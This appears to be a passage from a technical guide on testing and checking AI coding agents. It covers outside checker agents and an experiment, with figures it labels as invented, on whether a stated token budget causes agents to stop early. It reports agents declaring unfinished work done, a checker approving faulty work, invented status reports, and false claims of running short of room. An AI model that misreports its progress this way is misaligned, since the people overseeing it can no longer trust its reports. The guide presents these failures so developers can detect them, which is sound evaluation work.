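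None of these prompts guarantees that the work is complete. Anthropic's November 2025 post describes an agent in a later session that saw earlier agents' progress and declared the job done. To prevent this, Anthropic had the first agent write a list of more than 200 required features, all initially marked as failing, so that an agent could compare the project with the full list. But whoever updates the list could mark a broken feature as passing, so the harness should run the tests itself where it can.

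For work that simple tests don't cover, Anthropic used a separate agent to click through the running application. Before each stage, the building agent and the testing agent agreed on what would count as done. The stage for a game-making program's level editor had 27 criteria. If the result fell below the required standard on any measure, the builder got specific feedback and had to continue.

The checker caught omissions that were easy to miss. In a music program built with Opus 4.6, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound, and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. Anthropic doesn't attribute these gaps to a token budget, but an outside check has the advantage of catching unfinished work whatever the reason.

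The first version of the checker sometimes found a real fault, rated it unimportant, and approved the work. The engineer had to revise its prompt several times before finding its grades reasonable. For the game maker, the full harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. The engineer could play the game that the harness produced, while the single agent's game didn't respond to input. The two runs differed in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much the checker contributed.

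Anthropic's guidance on checking a model's work now differs between models. For Fable 5, Anthropic says separate checking agents with a fresh context tend to do better than self-criticism. It also recommends instructing the model to compare every progress claim with a tool result from the session. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. For Opus 5, Anthropic advises removing instructions to verify, because the model already checks its own work and the extra steps waste tokens. Using an ordinary program to run the tests and confirm that the branch contains code avoids most of that extra token use.

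An outside check lets the harness send the agent back to work after a premature stop, so the stop only delays the task, though the check doesn't remove the false urgency itself.

### A test with one real limit and several stated ones

A developer can test whether an agent stops because of its assumed budget by keeping the real limit fixed and varying only the limit stated in the prompt. The tasks should have results that a program can verify. Trial runs without a stated budget show how many tokens the tasks normally take, and every budget in the test should be comfortably above that amount.

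The developer should assign runs to the stated budgets at random and keep everything else in the harness the same, including the wording and position of the statement. The model must not receive a conflicting figure from elsewhere. This is a problem with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic's service adds its own count. At every stop, the developer records how many tokens remain under the stated and real limits, whether the work passes the outside check, and whether the agent claims to be short of room.

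The following figures are invented. The developer runs 50 tasks four times each under each condition, for 200 runs per condition. In the trial runs, 99% of successful attempts took fewer than 80,000 tokens. The software allows 200,000 tokens in every run.

| Stated budget | Finished | Unfinished, claimed a shortage | Unfinished, no such claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 | 34 | 26 |
| 200,000 | 160 | 18 | 22 |
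| 1,000,000 | 174 | 4 | 22 |
| None | 170 | 7 | 23 |

Completion rises from 70% with the smallest stated budget to 87% with the largest. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 4 percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. Repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so the developer should also compare the conditions task by task.

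The agent had enough room in nearly all of these runs, so the stated budget caused most of the extra stops. The number of unfinished runs in which the agent didn't claim a shortage hardly changed, which suggests that most of those runs had another cause. If the claims had disappeared but the number of unfinished runs had stayed at 60, the budget would have been an excuse for stopping rather than the cause. If the number of unfinished runs without a claim had fallen sharply, that would have meant the budget affected the agent even when the agent didn't mention it.

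The agent did about as well with no stated budget as with a stated budget of a million tokens, so the developer doesn't need to give it a false number.

Whether a particular stop was premature depends on how much work was left, which these totals don't show. The developer can estimate the remaining work by saving the state at each stop and resuming from it with a request to continue and a stated budget of a million tokens. Four invented stops from the 100,000-token condition illustrate the possible results.

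| Stop | Tokens used | Left of the stated budget | Further tokens needed | Claimed a shortage | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55,000 | 45,000 | 12,000 | Yes | Premature |
| B | 92,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 | Yes | Justified by the stated budget |
| C | 60,000 | 40,000 | Still unfinished after 140,000 | Yes | Probably inability |
| D | 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | No | Premature, cause unclear |

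Judging by the agent's remarks alone would misclassify stop C and miss stop D. In stop B, the agent acted sensibly on the number it received, although the software would have allowed another 108,000 tokens. The developer should correct that number instead of trying to make the agent more persistent.

One resumed run gives only a rough estimate of the work left. Bai and colleagues found that token use often varies by a factor of two between attempts at the same task, so it is safer to resume each stopped run several times and call the stop premature only if the agent had at least twice the room it needed. The request to continue may also help by itself. The developer can check this by resuming the same runs with the same request but leaving the stated budget at 100,000 tokens. If the agent finishes equally often, it needed a prompt to continue, not a larger budget.

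A test of this size can miss rare failures. If an agent stops needlessly once in 1,000 runs on average, a 200-run test has about an 82% chance of missing it. The developer also can't learn much from 80,000-token tasks about a session that lasts all day and compacts its context repeatedly. Testing such sessions requires longer tasks, with compactions at the same points in every condition.
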